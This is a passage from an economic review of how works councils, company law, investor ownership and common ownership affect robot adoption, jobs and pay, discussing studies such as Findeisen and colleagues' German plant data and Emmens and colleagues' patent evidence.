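Findeisen and colleagues linked the plant survey to social security records, so they could follow people even after they left a plant. They studied production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at their plant for at least two years before it bought its first robots. They matched each of them with a worker of the same sex, nationality, type of job and industry, and with similar pay and experience, at a plant of similar size without robots. Either both workers in a pair had a works council or neither did. They followed 17,721 workers at 718 plants from four years before the robots arrived to three years after.

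This design removes the general tendency of people to stay longer at plants with councils. The percentages below are invented to show how, but the differences match the study's main result:

| Share still at the same plant after three years | Similar plants without robots | Plants that bought robots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a works council | 89% | 93% | +4 points |
| Without a works council | 86% | 86% | 0 |

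In this example, workers at plants with councils are 3 points more likely to stay even without robots. The researchers compare only the last column to see whether robots changed retention more in one kind of plant than in the other. The actual gain of about 4 points is large, because on average only 12 per cent of all workers had left after three years. It was about the same for older and younger workers, and for routine and more skilled jobs.

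Keeping a job at one plant matters less if the worker can easily find another. Three years after the robots came, workers at plants without councils were up to 1 percentage point less likely to have a job anywhere, while those at plants with councils were as likely to have one as their counterparts. Younger workers who left usually found new work quickly. Workers aged 55 and over often did not, and without a council their chance of having a job fell by about 3 percentage points. Councils offset about 2 of those points. The researchers counted people as having a job if they worked at least one day in the year, which leaves out most spells of unemployment shorter than a year. When they counted days of work instead, older workers again benefited most from councils.

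The press release about the study, *Technologisation*, from the Mannheim research institute ZEW, presents robots as often bringing job cuts that works councils prevent. This overstates the results. At plants without councils, production workers as a whole were no more likely to leave after robots arrived, and total employment did not differ between plants with and without councils. The clearest harm was to older workers and to the pay of people in routine jobs.

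### Protection from pay cuts

Councils do not negotiate wages, but they have a say in each worker's pay grade. This matters when a robot takes over the skilled part of a job and the employer wants to move the worker to a lower grade. Routine manual workers who stayed at their plant earned about 3.5 per cent more, relative to similar workers elsewhere, if the plant had a council. They typically earned about €95 a day, so the difference was a little over €3. The estimate for older workers was similar but less certain, and there was no effect for production workers as a whole.

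The gap opened because pay fell at plants without councils while staying roughly level at plants with them. If the robots had made workers' skills more valuable, one would expect their pay to rise, so the result looks more like protection from displacement than augmentation. But councils' limited role in setting wages could also explain why pay did not rise.

The pay comparison covers only workers who stayed at their plants. If some workers left plants without councils because they faced the deepest pay cuts, the true difference is larger than 3.5 per cent.

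In a later summary, Findeisen and colleagues report that works councils also limited the earnings gains of workers outside production, who were the most likely to gain from robots. This is partly why inequality rose less within plants that had councils.

### Why councils mattered only where workers were easy to replace

An employer may want to keep its workers even if no council defends them. Suppose a robot takes over a welder's task, and retraining the welder for another job in the plant costs €8,000. If there are plenty of applicants, dismissing the welder and recruiting someone from outside costs €5,000, so the employer prefers that. If applicants are scarce, it costs €12,000, and the employer retrains the welder.

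Now suppose a council can make the dismissal slower and €4,000 more expensive. When applicants are plentiful, replacing the welder then costs €9,000, so the employer retrains them instead. The employer would have retrained the welder anyway if applicants were scarce, so the council changes the outcome only when workers are easy to replace.

For each plant, Findeisen and colleagues compared the number of local vacancies with the number of local job seekers for the kinds of workers the plant employs. In the quarter of plants where replacements were easiest to find, councils clearly raised the share of workers who stayed. In the other three-quarters, workers were about equally likely to stay with or without a council. When the researchers divided the plants into two halves instead, the effect in the half with more job seekers was weaker than in that quarter, as one would expect if it fades as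 workers become scarcer.

The result depends on few plants. The survey contains 215 first-time robot users. A quarter of them would be about 50, and fewer than half of those would have a council. But the result fits the rest of the evidence, and it implies that councils matter most in a recession. German unemployment was low and falling between 2015 and 2018, so the study's average effect could be smaller than it would be in a recession.

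### Training, types of robot and productivity

To see how plants kept more of their workers, Findeisen and colleagues compared first-time robot users with and without councils. They took account of size, industry, age and skill level, but they treat these comparisons as descriptive, because the plants could differ in other ways. The table gives the figure for plants with councils minus the figure for plants without:

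| | 2 to 4 years before | Year before and year of adoption | 1 to 2 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in training | +5 points | **+15 points** | +7 points |
| Value added per worker | +12% | +16% | **+30%** |
| New hires in the first half of the year | −3 | **−7** | −4 |
| Total number of employees | +1% | −2% | −5% |

Only the differences in bold are statistically significant.

About 30 per cent of workers at an average plant received training in a given year, so a 15-point gap between plants with and without a works council is large. The gap appeared when the robots were introduced, which suggests that plants with councils were preparing their own staff for the new work. Job security may also have made workers more willing to train, as Freeman and Lazear argued. The pattern is less clear for workers in simple jobs, who are most at risk. Their training rate was already about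 12 points higher at plants with councils before the robots arrived, and it was 15 points higher at adoption. The margin of error is wide, so the increase could be small.

Plants with councils had about as many robots per worker as other plants, but the share of their robots that worked behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher. The average share was 68 per cent. They also had fewer robots that cost less than €50,000, though this difference was not significant. Findeisen and colleagues use the fence and the price as signs of quality, because large fenced robots are usually faster and more productive.

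The choice of fenced robots does not obviously favour workers. A fenced robot does its task alone, while cheap robots are more often "cobots", which share tasks with a person. If councils push companies towards technology that works alongside people, we would expect them to favour cobots. They may prefer fenced robots for safety, since a fence keeps people away from dangerous machinery. They may also care less about whether a robot replaces a task than about what the worker does next.

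The higher productivity could come from better robots and better-trained staff, or from plants rejecting weak projects because they take into account part of the cost of displacement. The findings on training and robot types somewhat support the first explanation. If plants were rejecting projects, one would also expect a drop in adoption, but the comparison of all German plants found no clear drop.

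The estimated productivity gap of 12 per cent before the robots arrived has such a wide margin of error that the true gap could already have been 30 per cent. Average value added per worker across all first-time users was about 4 per cent lower after adoption, so the gap may have widened as much because productivity fell at plants without councils as because it rose at plants with them.

### The people plants did not hire

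Plants with and without councils ended up with about the same number of employees. If a plant with 400 production workers keeps 16 more of them over three years, and its total workforce is no larger than it would have been, it must have hired 16 fewer people. The hiring figures are consistent with this. Around the time of adoption, plants with councils hired about 7 fewer people in the first half of the year than plants without them, compared with an average of 14 hires among all first-time robot users. Roughly half of that 7-person gap existed before the plants adopted robots.

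This fits the theory that representatives protect insiders, since current staff gained job security while people looking for work at the plant found fewer openings. The main study's records cover only workers who had already been at the plant for two years, so it cannot show what happened to people who were not hired. Some of them probably found similar jobs elsewhere and lost little. Others may have started their careers in worse jobs or spent longer unemployed.

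The protection mattered most to older workers, who found it hardest to get another job. But it also covered younger staff, who had little need for it because they found new work easily.

### Could something else explain the results?

Plants with councils are larger, more productive and better paying than those without. The study removes lasting differences between workers by comparing each person with themselves over time, and the pairs always have the same council status. It cannot remove differences that matter only when robots arrive. For example, a plant with a council may also have a large personnel department that is good at moving people between jobs, and would have it even without the council.

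Wage agreements are another possible explanation. German plants with councils are more likely to have an agreement with a union, and the union might protect pay grades and jobs whether or not there is a council. The matching variables do not include these agreements, so the estimated effect of councils may include some of the effect of wage agreements.

Plants also tend to buy robots when business is good. Growing orders give a plant more reason to keep its staff, which could explain why robot adoption was linked to more people staying, even though robots take over tasks. To check this, the researchers controlled for investment in information technology and in buildings, which is a sign of expansion. The estimated effect then built up more slowly and ended up larger, but was less certain. Allowing large and small plants to develop differently barely changed the results.

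A more basic problem is that all the findings about workers come from plants that bought robots. If a council persuades management to drop a robot that would have displaced many people, that plant is missing from the group of adopters, and only plants with less harmful robots remain. Workers at adopting plants with councils would then look well protected even if councils did nothing for them once the robots arrived, because the councils had influenced which robots the plants bought. The comparison would also miss workers who kept their jobs because no robot came, and output that the plant lost by not buying one.

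The published margins of error are probably too narrow. They were calculated as if each pair of workers were separate evidence, but workers at the same plant get robots at the same time and are affected by the same other events, such as a new manager or the loss of a big customer. Only about 90 plants with a council and 120 without were using robots for the first time.

Most first-time users also adopted robots on a small scale. They averaged between three and four robots in 2018, while plants that had already used robots in 2014 averaged 44. The study therefore excludes most large car factories, where councils may have more power or face much larger changes.

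A better test would need some plants to gain a stronger council for reasons unrelated to technology. German law offers one possibility, because a plant with at least 200 employees must release one council member from ordinary work. Genz and colleagues found that, among plants with 200 to 500 employees, attention to digital technology was about 0.7 points lower on the ten-point scale in plants with councils than in those without. But they did not compare plants just above and below the 200-employee threshold, so they could not separate the effect of a full-time representative from other effects of plant size.

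## Do stakeholder-oriented countries and companies automate less?

The German plants in the works council studies all operate under the same company law, so comparing them cannot show the law's effect, but company law varies a good deal between countries. Sweden, like Germany, gives workers seats on company boards. Japan does not, but its large companies have traditionally treated long-term employment as one of their aims, so economists usually count it as a stakeholder regime too. If companies that weigh workers' interests automate less, these three countries should have fewer robots than the United States.

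### Robots per worker

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, counts the industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees, a measure known as robot density. Two trade news articles, Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) and Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, report its figures for 2025, when the world average was 152:

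| Country | Robot density | Workers' right to board seats in private companies |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | No |
| Singapore | 873 | No |
| Germany | 469 | Yes |
| Japan | 452 | No |
| Sweden | 392 | Yes |
| Denmark | 352 | Yes |
| United States | 323 | No |
| Canada | 242 | No |
| Finland | 183 | Yes, though weak |

Germany, Japan and Sweden have between 21 and 45 per cent more robots per worker than the United States, so stakeholder regimes do not prevent heavy use of robots. Workers' right to board seats does not explain the ranking either. The two countries with the most robots per worker have no such right, and Finland, where workers have a similar right, has less than half of Sweden's density.

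Density can also rise without anyone buying a robot. A country with 4,000 robots and 100,000 manufacturing workers has a density of 400, and if 20,000 of those workers lose their jobs for any reason, its density rises to 500. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* attributes Singapore's high figure partly to its small manufacturing workforce.

The pattern is different for new purchases. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, US companies installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025, 12 per cent more than the year before. Installations fell by 19 per cent in Japan, to about 36,200, and by 8 per cent in Germany, to fewer than 25,000. Company law changed little in any of these countries that year, so other factors evidently have a large effect on robot purchases.

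### Older workers and more car factories

Manual production work falls mostly to young and middle-aged people. When a country's workforce ages quickly, companies run short of them, their wages rise, and robots become cheaper by comparison. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, tested this with IFR data for 1993 to 2014, measuring ageing by the ratio of workers over 55 to those aged 21 to 55. When one country's ratio rose by 10 percentage points more than another's, its number of robots per thousand workers rose by 1.6 more. The average rise was 3. Ageing alone explained about 35 per cent of the differences in robot adoption between countries. If the United States had had Germany's demographic trends, the gap in robot adoption between them would have been half as large.

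Automation might itself affect the age of the workforce, for example if countries with many robots attract fewer young migrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted ageing from past birth rates, which later robots cannot have changed, and found much the same relationship. It also held after they took labour-market institutions into account, so institutions do not explain the effect of ageing, though they could still have an effect of their own. Ageing leaves half of the gap between Germany and the United States unexplained, and Presidente's finding that labour-friendly countries invest more in robots suggests that institutions may be one of the other causes.

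Countries that aged faster also imported more automatic welding machines and numerically controlled machines, but not more computers or manual machine tools, which mostly help workers instead of replacing them. Companies therefore choose different kinds of technology when their circumstances change, and trade statistics are detailed enough to show it.

The mix of industries matters as well, because car and electronics makers buy the most robots. For example, car makers in two countries might use 1,000 robots per 10,000 workers, and all other manufacturers 100. If car makers employ a fifth of manufacturing workers in one country and a twentieth in the other, the countries' robot densities are 280 and 145, even though companies in the same industry behave identically.

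However, industry mix may itself depend on governance. Peter Hall and David Soskice argued in *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001) that patient finance, vocational training and secure jobs help explain why Germany specialises in advanced engineering. If they are right, adjusting for industry removes part of governance's effect on automation. Without that adjustment, though, researchers may attribute to company law the effects of other factors that brought car factories to Germany.

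### What robots did to jobs in three countries

Companies in stakeholder regimes could buy as many robots as others and still treat their workers differently. The best-known US estimates of how robots affect jobs come from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs*, which compared local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Nobody records how many robots each area has, so the paper calculated each area's exposure from its mix of industries. If car makers nationally add 100 robots per 1,000 workers, the predicted increase is 20 per 1,000 in an area where 20 per cent of workers are in car plants, and 2 per 1,000 where 2 per cent are.

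Employment and wages fell in the more exposed areas relative to the others. In the version published in 2020, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the US population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent. The fall in employment is equivalent to roughly three jobs per robot.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to 402 German counties in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) used a different method for Japan in *Robots and Employment*. They compared industries and areas that relied on different kinds of robot, because some kinds, such as welding robots, became cheaper faster than others.

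| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 | 1978–2017 |
| Source of the differences in robot use | Local industries | Local industries | Prices of different kinds of robot |
| Effect on total employment | Fell | No clear change | Rose |

Robots displaced manufacturing work in Germany, but the effect was about half as large as in the United States. New service jobs, mainly in firms that serve other local businesses, made up for the lost manufacturing jobs. Workers who already had manufacturing jobs became more likely to stay at their plant, usually in a new role with better pay, while fewer young people started their careers in manufacturing. Average earnings hardly changed, because gains for those who stayed offset large losses for those who had to leave.

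Labour shortages could account for much of the contrast, even if company law were the same in each country. When a robot does a job that a company could not fill, no worker is displaced. MIT News reports Acemoglu's view that this may be why South Korea, Japan and Germany, which were ageing fastest, avoided labour-market outcomes as bad as those in the United States. In his account, German companies more often used robots to make up for missing workers, while American companies more often used them to replace existing workers.

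### Why these comparisons cannot isolate company law

Dauth and colleagues found that manufacturing job losses were concentrated in German areas with weaker unions. The rules on board seats and works councils are national, so they cannot explain differences between German counties. Union strength might explain them, and so might works councils, which workers have to set up themselves and which may be more common where unions are strong. Areas with strong unions could also have different kinds of factories.

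The United States is a useful comparison because it has unions but no right to worker directors. Huetsch (2024) compared American local labour markets since 1980 and argues that unions shift the burden of automation from older workers to younger ones. Layoffs are more expensive for a unionised company, so it hires fewer people instead, sometimes before the machines arrive. The German results look similar, so much of that pattern may come from high dismissal costs, which a country could have without changing who controls its companies.

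A more basic problem is that the robot data give only the total number of robots in each industry, from which researchers predict each area's exposure. Because the data don't show individual companies' purchases, researchers cannot use them to compare companies that have worker directors with those that do not. They could only compare whole countries, and the three countries also differ in training, dismissal law, unemployment benefits and exports.

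Exports could distort the comparison. Findeisen and colleagues point to research showing that plants that adopt robots tend to grow, often at the expense of their competitors. If those competitors are abroad, a country that automates early can gain jobs that another country loses. Germany and Japan both export many cars, and Acemoglu and Restrepo count six major robot manufacturers with headquarters in each, against one in the United States. Some of the American job losses could result from the success of German and Japanese exporters.

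Causation may also run from automation to worker institutions. Balcázar (2022), in *Unions and robots*, found that robot adoption reduced union membership in the United States from 2004 to 2014. His explanation is that robots make skilled workers more productive, so they give up more when they spend time on union activity. A country may therefore have kept strong worker institutions partly because automation displaced few of its workers.

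### Laws that let directors consider workers

American company law allows a cleaner comparison, because each state writes its own and a company can incorporate in any of them. Since the 1980s, more than thirty states have passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider the interests of employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. Delaware, where most large listed companies are incorporated, has no such statute. States adopted the laws in different years, so researchers can use difference-in-differences to compare companies incorporated in states that had just passed one with companies incorporated elsewhere.

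*The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* (Flammer and Kacperczyk, 2016) finds that after a state passed a constituency statute, its companies obtained more patents, and other inventors cited each patent more often. Flammer and Kacperczyk argue that employees experiment more when they expect the company to treat them well after a failure. Freeman and Lazear similarly argue that workers share more of what they know when they feel secure.

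Patent counts do not measure automation directly, though, because they include products such as shampoo as well as machines such as robot grippers. The effect was larger in industries that sell to consumers, which suggests that many of the extra patents covered products. Even a patent on a machine does not show that the company installed it. Acemoglu and Restrepo separated automation patents from others in their work on ageing, and the same could be done for companies under constituency statutes. The statutes would have encouraged the kind of innovation that can create new tasks if the extra patents were mostly for new products, but could have sped up automation if they were mostly for industrial machinery.

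A more direct test is whether directors use the freedom the statutes give them. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, examines more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity buyers under these laws. Directors negotiated gains for shareholders, executives and themselves, but very rarely any meaningful protection for employees. Directors have real bargaining power in a sale, and workers' jobs are often at risk. A sale is not an automation decision, but if directors seldom protect workers even then, a law that merely permits them to do so probably has little effect on ordinary investment in machinery.

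### Managers protected from takeover

Shareholders of a listed company can also discipline managers by selling to a hostile bidder, who may replace the managers and cut costs. In the 1980s many US states made such takeovers harder with business combination laws, which stop a bidder from merging with the company for several years unless the board agrees. These laws gave managers more freedom from shareholders without giving workers any new rights.

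In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used data on individual plants to study the effects. Wages rose in the protected companies, especially for white-collar staff. These companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that many managers prefer to avoid difficult decisions and conflict with their own workers when they can.

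They measured wages, plant closures and productivity, but not machines. Their results are consistent with slower automation, because new plants usually have newer equipment and old plants keep jobs that modern ones would not need. But the lower productivity could equally come from slack management using the same machines.

The welfare effects are also mixed. Keeping an old plant open avoids losses for its workers, and these could outweigh some lost profit if the workers earn much more there than they could elsewhere. But fewer new plants means fewer new jobs, and possibly fewer new tasks. The higher wages also increase the savings from automating, so the laws could have led to more automation later if takeover pressure returned. Later research by Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry gives reason for caution about the whole design. Many companies already had other takeover defences, some at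 least as strong as the new laws, so it is unclear how much protection each law added.

### Directors' duties and AI layoffs

Company law in most countries requires directors to act in the best interests of the company, but countries define those interests differently. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines how far this duty lets boards consider employees when they adopt AI. It describes four models, ranging from shareholder primacy to a duty that covers all stakeholders, and discusses the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and India.

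The earlier machine, which saves the company 3 an hour and costs the displaced worker 8, shows how the laws differ. A British director must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders while having regard to employees' interests, so one who considers the worker's loss and still buys the machine has complied. Canadian law allows directors to consider employees but does not require it. Indian law goes furthest, requiring directors to act in the best interests of employees as well as shareholders. But it does not specify how to weigh a loss to one group against a gain to the other, so an Indian director could probably defend either buying the machine or rejecting it.

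Employees can rarely enforce these duties. Directors owe them to the company, so workers who lose their jobs to AI have to rely on employment law, which usually requires only that employers choose people for redundancy fairly. According to the article, replacing someone with an AI tool is not in itself unfair dismissal. It mentions an Irish case about a TikTok employee whose monitoring work was due to be done by AI. Courts are more likely to question directors who approve exaggerated claims about their company's use of AI. That scrutiny protects investors more than workers, although it might discourage a board from blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes.

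According to the article, reputation and public expectations are likely to influence boards more than lawsuits do. It recommends that companies be open about their plans, consult staff and retrain them where possible. It is a legal analysis and does not measure automation or layoffs. Researchers could use its four models to study whether companies in India replace fewer workers with AI than similar companies elsewhere, though they would face the same problems as the comparisons of robots.

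### Ratings and incidents

Investors who care about workers often rely on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. These ratings can reflect companies' self-reported policies and goals, so a company might score well for its retraining policy while automating faster than its rivals.

El Ghoul, Guedhami and colleagues (2026), in *When Automation Meets Accountability*, studied reported incidents, such as accidents, labour disputes and scandals, at 7,864 listed companies in 37 countries from 2007 to 2022. They found more incidents, especially environmental and social ones, at companies with more exposure to robots. They see this as a gap between private and social costs, because companies do not bear all the harm that a hasty reorganisation does to workers and communities. The link was stronger in competitive industries and weaker in countries with strong employment protection.

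This study examines how robots affect a company's conduct, not whether companies with better conduct buy fewer robots. It also has no data on how many robots each company owns. El Ghoul and colleagues divide an industry's robots in each country among its companies in proportion to their capital intensity, for example their fixed assets relative to sales. A company that accounts for a tenth of the industry's combined capital intensity in that country is assigned a tenth of the robots, even if its assets are mostly buildings.

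To show that robots cause the incidents, the study uses broadband access and an ageing population as outside influences on robot adoption. Broadband is a doubtful choice because the incident data come from news and other public sources, so better internet access may just make more incidents public. The finding on employment protection is more relevant to jobs, but it again concerns dismissal law, not directors' duties.

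### Shareholder proposals on AI and the workforce

Shareholders can also press managers directly by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, though in the United States the result seldom binds the board. *Technology governance shareholder activism* counts these proposals at the fifty largest technology companies. The number of proposals to make technology less harmful to society grew rapidly from 2015, and they made up a fifth of all proposals by 2024. The study argues that shareholders should want fewer harmful side effects than executives do, and that campaigners turned to companies because they could not get laws passed. It finds that the proposals sometimes changed what a company did. The study does not measure how much any company automated, and the proposals covered many concerns about AI and cloud computing.

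Investors have only begun to ask about displacement. ICCR's *Opportunities for Shareholder Engagement*, a guide from a US coalition of faith-based and other investors, lists questions for investors to ask companies. Most are about surveillance, discrimination, privacy and union rights. A few are directly about jobs, such as whether the company has assessed AI's effect on its workforce, whether it gives workers notice or bargains with them before introducing new technology, and whether it has a plan for people displaced by AI. The plan could include training, fair pay and priority for other skilled jobs.

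Two proposals of this kind drew unusually high support in 2024. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines they had adopted for it. Both proposals failed, with about 37 per cent of votes in favour at Apple and 43 per cent at Netflix. Neither would have limited automation, and investors could have supported them because they worried about layoffs or because they wanted to know whether the company was adopting AI quickly enough.

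## Do large investment funds push companies to automate?

Large investment funds could affect automation in two ways, even without putting proposals to annual meetings. A fund with a big stake in one company has more power to make its managers cut labour costs. A fund with stakes in several companies that hire in the same area may prefer that they automate rather than compete for workers and bid up one another's wages. Economists have linked big stakes to job losses, and shared ownership to more patents on automation.

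### Big stakes and job cuts

Institutional investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, invest other people's money. Between 1980 and 2014, the share of the average US listed company that institutions held in blocks, meaning stakes of more than 5 per cent, tripled to over 20 per cent. In *Shareholder Power and the Decline of Labor*, Falato, Kim and von Wachter (2022) linked ownership records to Census Bureau data on these companies' individual workplaces from 1982 to 2015, giving about 7.3 million yearly observations.

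Researchers followed the same workplaces over time and accounted for changes in each industry. When a company's five largest institutional owners increased their combined stake by 10 percentage points, its workplaces employed 2.3 per cent fewer people and paid 2.5 per cent less in total wages. In manufacturing, the falls were 2.9 and 3.2 per cent. Higher total institutional ownership was associated with slightly higher employment, so the losses come from ownership being concentrated among a few institutions.

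Funds might buy into companies that are about to shrink. To check this, Falato and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare companies where block ownership jumped by at least 5 percentage points with companies where institutional ownership rose just as much without such a jump. Two years after the jump, employment and payroll were each about 2.2 per cent lower in the first group than in the second, and after five years the gap was 2.4 to 2.6 per cent. An earlier decline is unlikely to explain the gap, because employment followed similar paths in both groups before the jump. But the comparison cannot rule out that funds bought blocks because they foresaw restructurings that would have happened anyway.

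### Fewer workers, but probably not more machines

Falato and colleagues examine jobs, pay, shareholder returns and productivity, so any sign of automation has to appear in the productivity figures. Suppose a company has 100 workers and $20 million in sales, or $200,000 per worker. If it replaces two workers with machines and sales stay the same, sales per worker rise to about $204,000. This happens even with so-so automation, because sales per worker exclude the cost of the machines.

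Instead, sales per worker were 4.1 per cent lower in the year after block ownership rose by 10 percentage points. Since these companies also had fewer workers, their total sales must have fallen by more than 5 per cent. The fall in sales per worker faded over two to three years, but no gain followed. A gain of about 2 per cent, as in the example, could be too small to detect, so some of the lost jobs may have gone to machines. But most of the evidence suggests that the companies became smaller and paid their workers less.

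Shareholder returns, measured by growth in stock-market value per worker, were nevertheless 6.3 per cent higher, though a little of that arises because there were fewer workers to divide by. Falato and colleagues conclude that powerful owners mainly moved money from workers to themselves. The pattern across industries supports this. Where no workers had union coverage, a 10-point rise in the largest owner's stake went with 4.1 per cent fewer jobs, but where unions covered about 18 per cent of workers, the loss was only 0.7 per cent. Losses were also larger in areas where a few employers dominated hiring. When the researchers gave big workplaces more weight, the effect on employment growth nearly vanished, but pay per worker still grew more slowly, which can happen without new technology.

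Falato and colleagues find no efficiency gain when owners become more powerful, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan's work on takeover laws had suggested that shareholder pressure makes companies more efficient. Falato and colleagues roughly estimate that the growth of concentrated ownership could explain about a quarter of the fall in labour's share of US income. If that is even partly right, some of the decline that other economists attribute to machines came from owners' stronger bargaining position.

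Job losses were largest where activist funds, which campaign publicly for changes at a company, held more of the institutional stake. Funds that invest in a few companies for the long term were also associated with job losses, though much smaller ones. Employment and payroll were higher where funds that behave like index funds held more.

### Why an owner of two local employers might prefer machines

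Common ownership can change a company's decisions even if no fund has a larger stake than before. Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *From Shares to Machines*, assume that managers act for their shareholders, and that shareholders who also own a second company care about its profits too. Company *f* then maximises

π_f + Σ λ_fj π_j

Here π_f is its own profit, π_j is the profit of another company *j*, and the weight λ_fj grows as the two companies' owners overlap. A weight of zero means that managers ignore the other company. (This λ has nothing to do with the share of income that workers spend in the industry, which had the same symbol in the model of lost demand.)

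The weight matters when a company is large enough to affect local wages. Suppose a town has two companies, each with 1,000 workers who earn $20 an hour. To attract one more worker, a company has to offer slightly more, and this raises everyone's wage in the town by 0.2 cents an hour. That adds $2 an hour to each company's wage bill. The cost of the new worker, as the company sees it, is

wage + rise in its own wage bill + λ × rise in the other company's wage bill

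| Weight on the other company's profit | Cost of one more worker, as the company sees it |
|---|---|
| 0 | $20 + $2 = $22 |
| 0.5 | $20 + $2 + $1 = $23 |
| 1 (one owner for both) | $20 + $2 + $2 = $24 |

If a machine can do the job for $22.50 an hour, a company with no shared owners hires the worker. A company buys the machine instead if it gives its neighbour's profits half as much weight as its own.

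Measured by total output, using the machine wastes $2.50 an hour, because it costs $22.50 and the worker would accept $20, roughly what that person could produce or enjoy elsewhere. The other $2 or $3 that the company counts as a cost of hiring is money that would have gone from owners to workers already in the town. Even a company with no shared owners would wrongly buy a machine that costs $21, and common ownership widens the range of machine costs at which companies make this mistake.

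Here companies automate too much to keep pay down, whereas with worker rents they do so because pay is high. A union agreement that fixes the wage for the whole area would weaken this motive, because hiring one more person would no longer raise everybody else's pay. The motive disappears if the two companies hire in different regions, since neither then affects the other's wages. Emmens and colleagues set out to test this last prediction.

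### What happened when investors merged

Suppose one fund owns 5 per cent of a company and another fund owns 5 per cent of its neighbour. If the funds merge, the two companies gain a common owner without having done anything to cause it. Emmens and colleagues used 53 mergers between US institutional investors from 1990 to 2010 and followed 1,923 listed companies that had at least one patent. They counted cases where only one of the merging funds had held more than a trivial stake in the company, so the merger hardly changed how concentrated the company's ownership was. This separates the effect of common ownership from the effect of large stakes.

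They then used workplace locations to split the companies into two groups. In the first, the merger linked a company to others that hired in the same commuting zone, the area within which people usually travel to work. In the second, the linked companies did not hire in the same zones. If shared owners encourage automation to hold down wages, only the first group should automate more.

Emmens and colleagues measured automation with a computer program that the economists Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann had trained on 560 patents sorted by hand. The program looks for word stems such as "automat", "execut" and "detect" and estimates whether a patent describes a device that carries out a process by itself. For example, an automatic taco machine counts as automation, but a golf ball does not.

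In the April 2026 version of their study, Emmens and colleagues estimated that a merger linking local employers raised a company's yearly chance of filing an automation patent by 22.7 percentage points, a 53 per cent increase on the usual chance of 43 per cent. In a June 2026 revision, they cut the estimate to 3.79 points, an increase of about 9 per cent. They also cut the estimated fall in yearly employment growth from about 23 points to 3.8. Both new figures are almost exactly one-sixth of the old ones. The smaller figures are the ones to use, because the study follows companies for six years after a merger and the April version probably presented the sum of six yearly effects as the effect in a single year.

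The increase came from patents on production processes, such as Ford's system for tracking cars through a factory, which fits the theory. Patents on automated products, such as a robot that cleans floors, did not increase, and neither did non-automation patents overall. Companies linked only to employers in other areas showed no clear change in automation patents. If investors had merged because they expected a wave of automation, automation patents should have increased at these companies too.

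The evidence on jobs is weaker. In April, the estimated fall in employment growth was about as large for companies without local overlap as for those with it, though it was too uncertain to count as a finding. In June, Emmens and colleagues reported that the effect disappears without overlap, but the group without overlap is about a third the size of the other, so an effect there is harder to detect.

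Even the revised effect on jobs looks too large. If employment grows 3.8 percentage points more slowly each year for six years, the company ends up with about 20 per cent fewer workers than it would have had. In the study of big stakes, a rise of 13 percentage points in block ownership was associated with a loss of about 2.4 per cent of jobs. It is hard to see why a merger between two outside investors, often with a few per cent of the shares each, should eliminate eight times as many jobs. The size of the effect is less reliable than its direction, partly because half of the companies in the patent study had fewer than 480 employees and many were growing fast, so their growth rates swing widely.

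### Patents are a loose measure of automation

A company can patent a machine and never build it, or build it only to sell to others. Most companies automate by buying equipment from suppliers, which does not show up in their own patents. Counting only patents on production processes helps, but the count still measures what companies invent, and only among companies that patent.

The program's category is also very wide. When Mann and Püttmann tested it on patents not used to train it, it wrongly labelled 23 per cent of the non-automation patents as automation and missed 22 per cent of the automation patents. In the data that Emmens and colleagues use, 53 per cent of patents count as automation, partly because words such as "input" and "output" are common in software and electronics patents. Some of these inventions probably help workers do more without replacing anyone. The sample also ends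 in 2012, and a company that rents an AI system today files no patent for it.

Patents could understate the effect, because an invention patented by one company may be used by another with the same owners. Hutschenreiter (2026), in *Common ownership, tacit know-how, and the market for technology*, finds that listed companies with the same owners are more likely to acquire patented technology from each other, especially when using it takes know-how that is hard to write down. But the finding covers all kinds of technology, so it does not show that machines which replace workers spread this way.

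### Do index funds influence managers?

The typical common owner is an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage the largest ones. Economists disagree about whether such funds change what managers do, because a fund that holds thousands of companies can give each one little attention. The model of shared owners assumes that well-governed managers already take all their shareholders' interests into account, so it does not explain how the funds would influence managers.

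Large investors may influence companies through the choice of chief executive. *Common Ownership and CEO Social Ties Across Portfolio Firms* (2026) also uses mergers of investors to study pairs of companies in the same industry. When a merger gave a pair a large owner in common, the chance that their chief executives had social ties roughly doubled. Managers who know each other can more easily learn about each other's plans, but such ties are not proof that they compete less for workers.

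Research on airlines suggests that index funds are not the shared owners that weaken competition. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* found that fares were higher when airlines shared owners other than the three big index managers, and lower when they shared those three. This agrees with the finding that workplaces had slightly more jobs where funds that behave like index funds held more of the institutional stake. The mergers in the patent study involved many kinds of institutions, and Emmens and colleagues report that their findings hold in data that end before the 2007 financial crisis, and so exclude BlackRock's purchase of a large index manager in 2009. Their results therefore support an effect of shared owners in general, but provide little evidence about index funds in particular.

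### When shared owners would slow automation

In the seven-company model of lost demand, shared ownership instead reduces automation. Each task a company automates costs it 5 cents in lost sales and costs its six rivals a combined 30 cents. If managers gave rivals' profits half the weight of their own, they would count 15 of those 30 cents, and the company would automate 50 per cent of its tasks instead of 65 per cent.

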